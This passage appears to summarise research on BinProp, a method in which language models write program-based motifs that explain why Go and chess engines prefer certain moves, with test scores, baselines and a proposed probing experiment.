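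To explain why one move is better than another, BinProp compares positions that follow from each move. It selects the motifs that best separate the two sets, giving more weight to those that are useful in general. Press and Golubev then test each motif on 24 new positions. Eight follow from the better move and keep its advantage, and eight follow from the worse move. The last eight start with the better move but lose the advantage later, which exposes motifs that only recognise an irrelevant detail of the position. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

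BinProp raised the average score in Go for all eight language models tested. The table shows the four highest-scoring models and compares BinProp with simply asking the same model for motifs.

| Language model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.245 | 0.300 |
| Opus 5 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.181 | 0.303 |
| Fable 5 | 0.159 | 0.314 |

When asked directly, the models often described incidental details of the position, such as three black stones on a particular stretch of the board. BinProp's motifs were more general. One estimates territory from the density of nearby stones. Another counts the stones in groups with only one or two liberties left and compares the two players' totals.

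The scores are low in absolute terms. Tossing a coin for each of the 24 positions would score 0.35 on average, more than any of the four models. The coin toss is a somewhat unfair baseline, because a motif tends to give the same result on similar boards, and one that gives the same result on all of them scores 0. Still, these motifs explain only a small part of why KataGo prefers a move.

Some evidence from chess suggests that the score measures something useful. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the higher-scoring one 60.8% of the time, though the uncertainty range just includes 50%. Press and Golubev also tested a commentary method that starts from 21 concept probes on Leela Chess Zero. It scored 0.051, while BinProp scored 0.296 with the same language model. A concept that a probe can detect in a network may therefore explain a particular move poorly.

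Because BinProp's motifs are programs, they can label any number of positions and could supply new concepts for probing. For example, a researcher could train a probe to detect the motif about groups with few liberties in the activations of Leela Zero, which receives no liberty counts as input, and then alter the activations that the probe relies on. If the evaluation changed in the expected direction, the network would be using something that corresponds to the motif, which a language model found without examining the network's internals.
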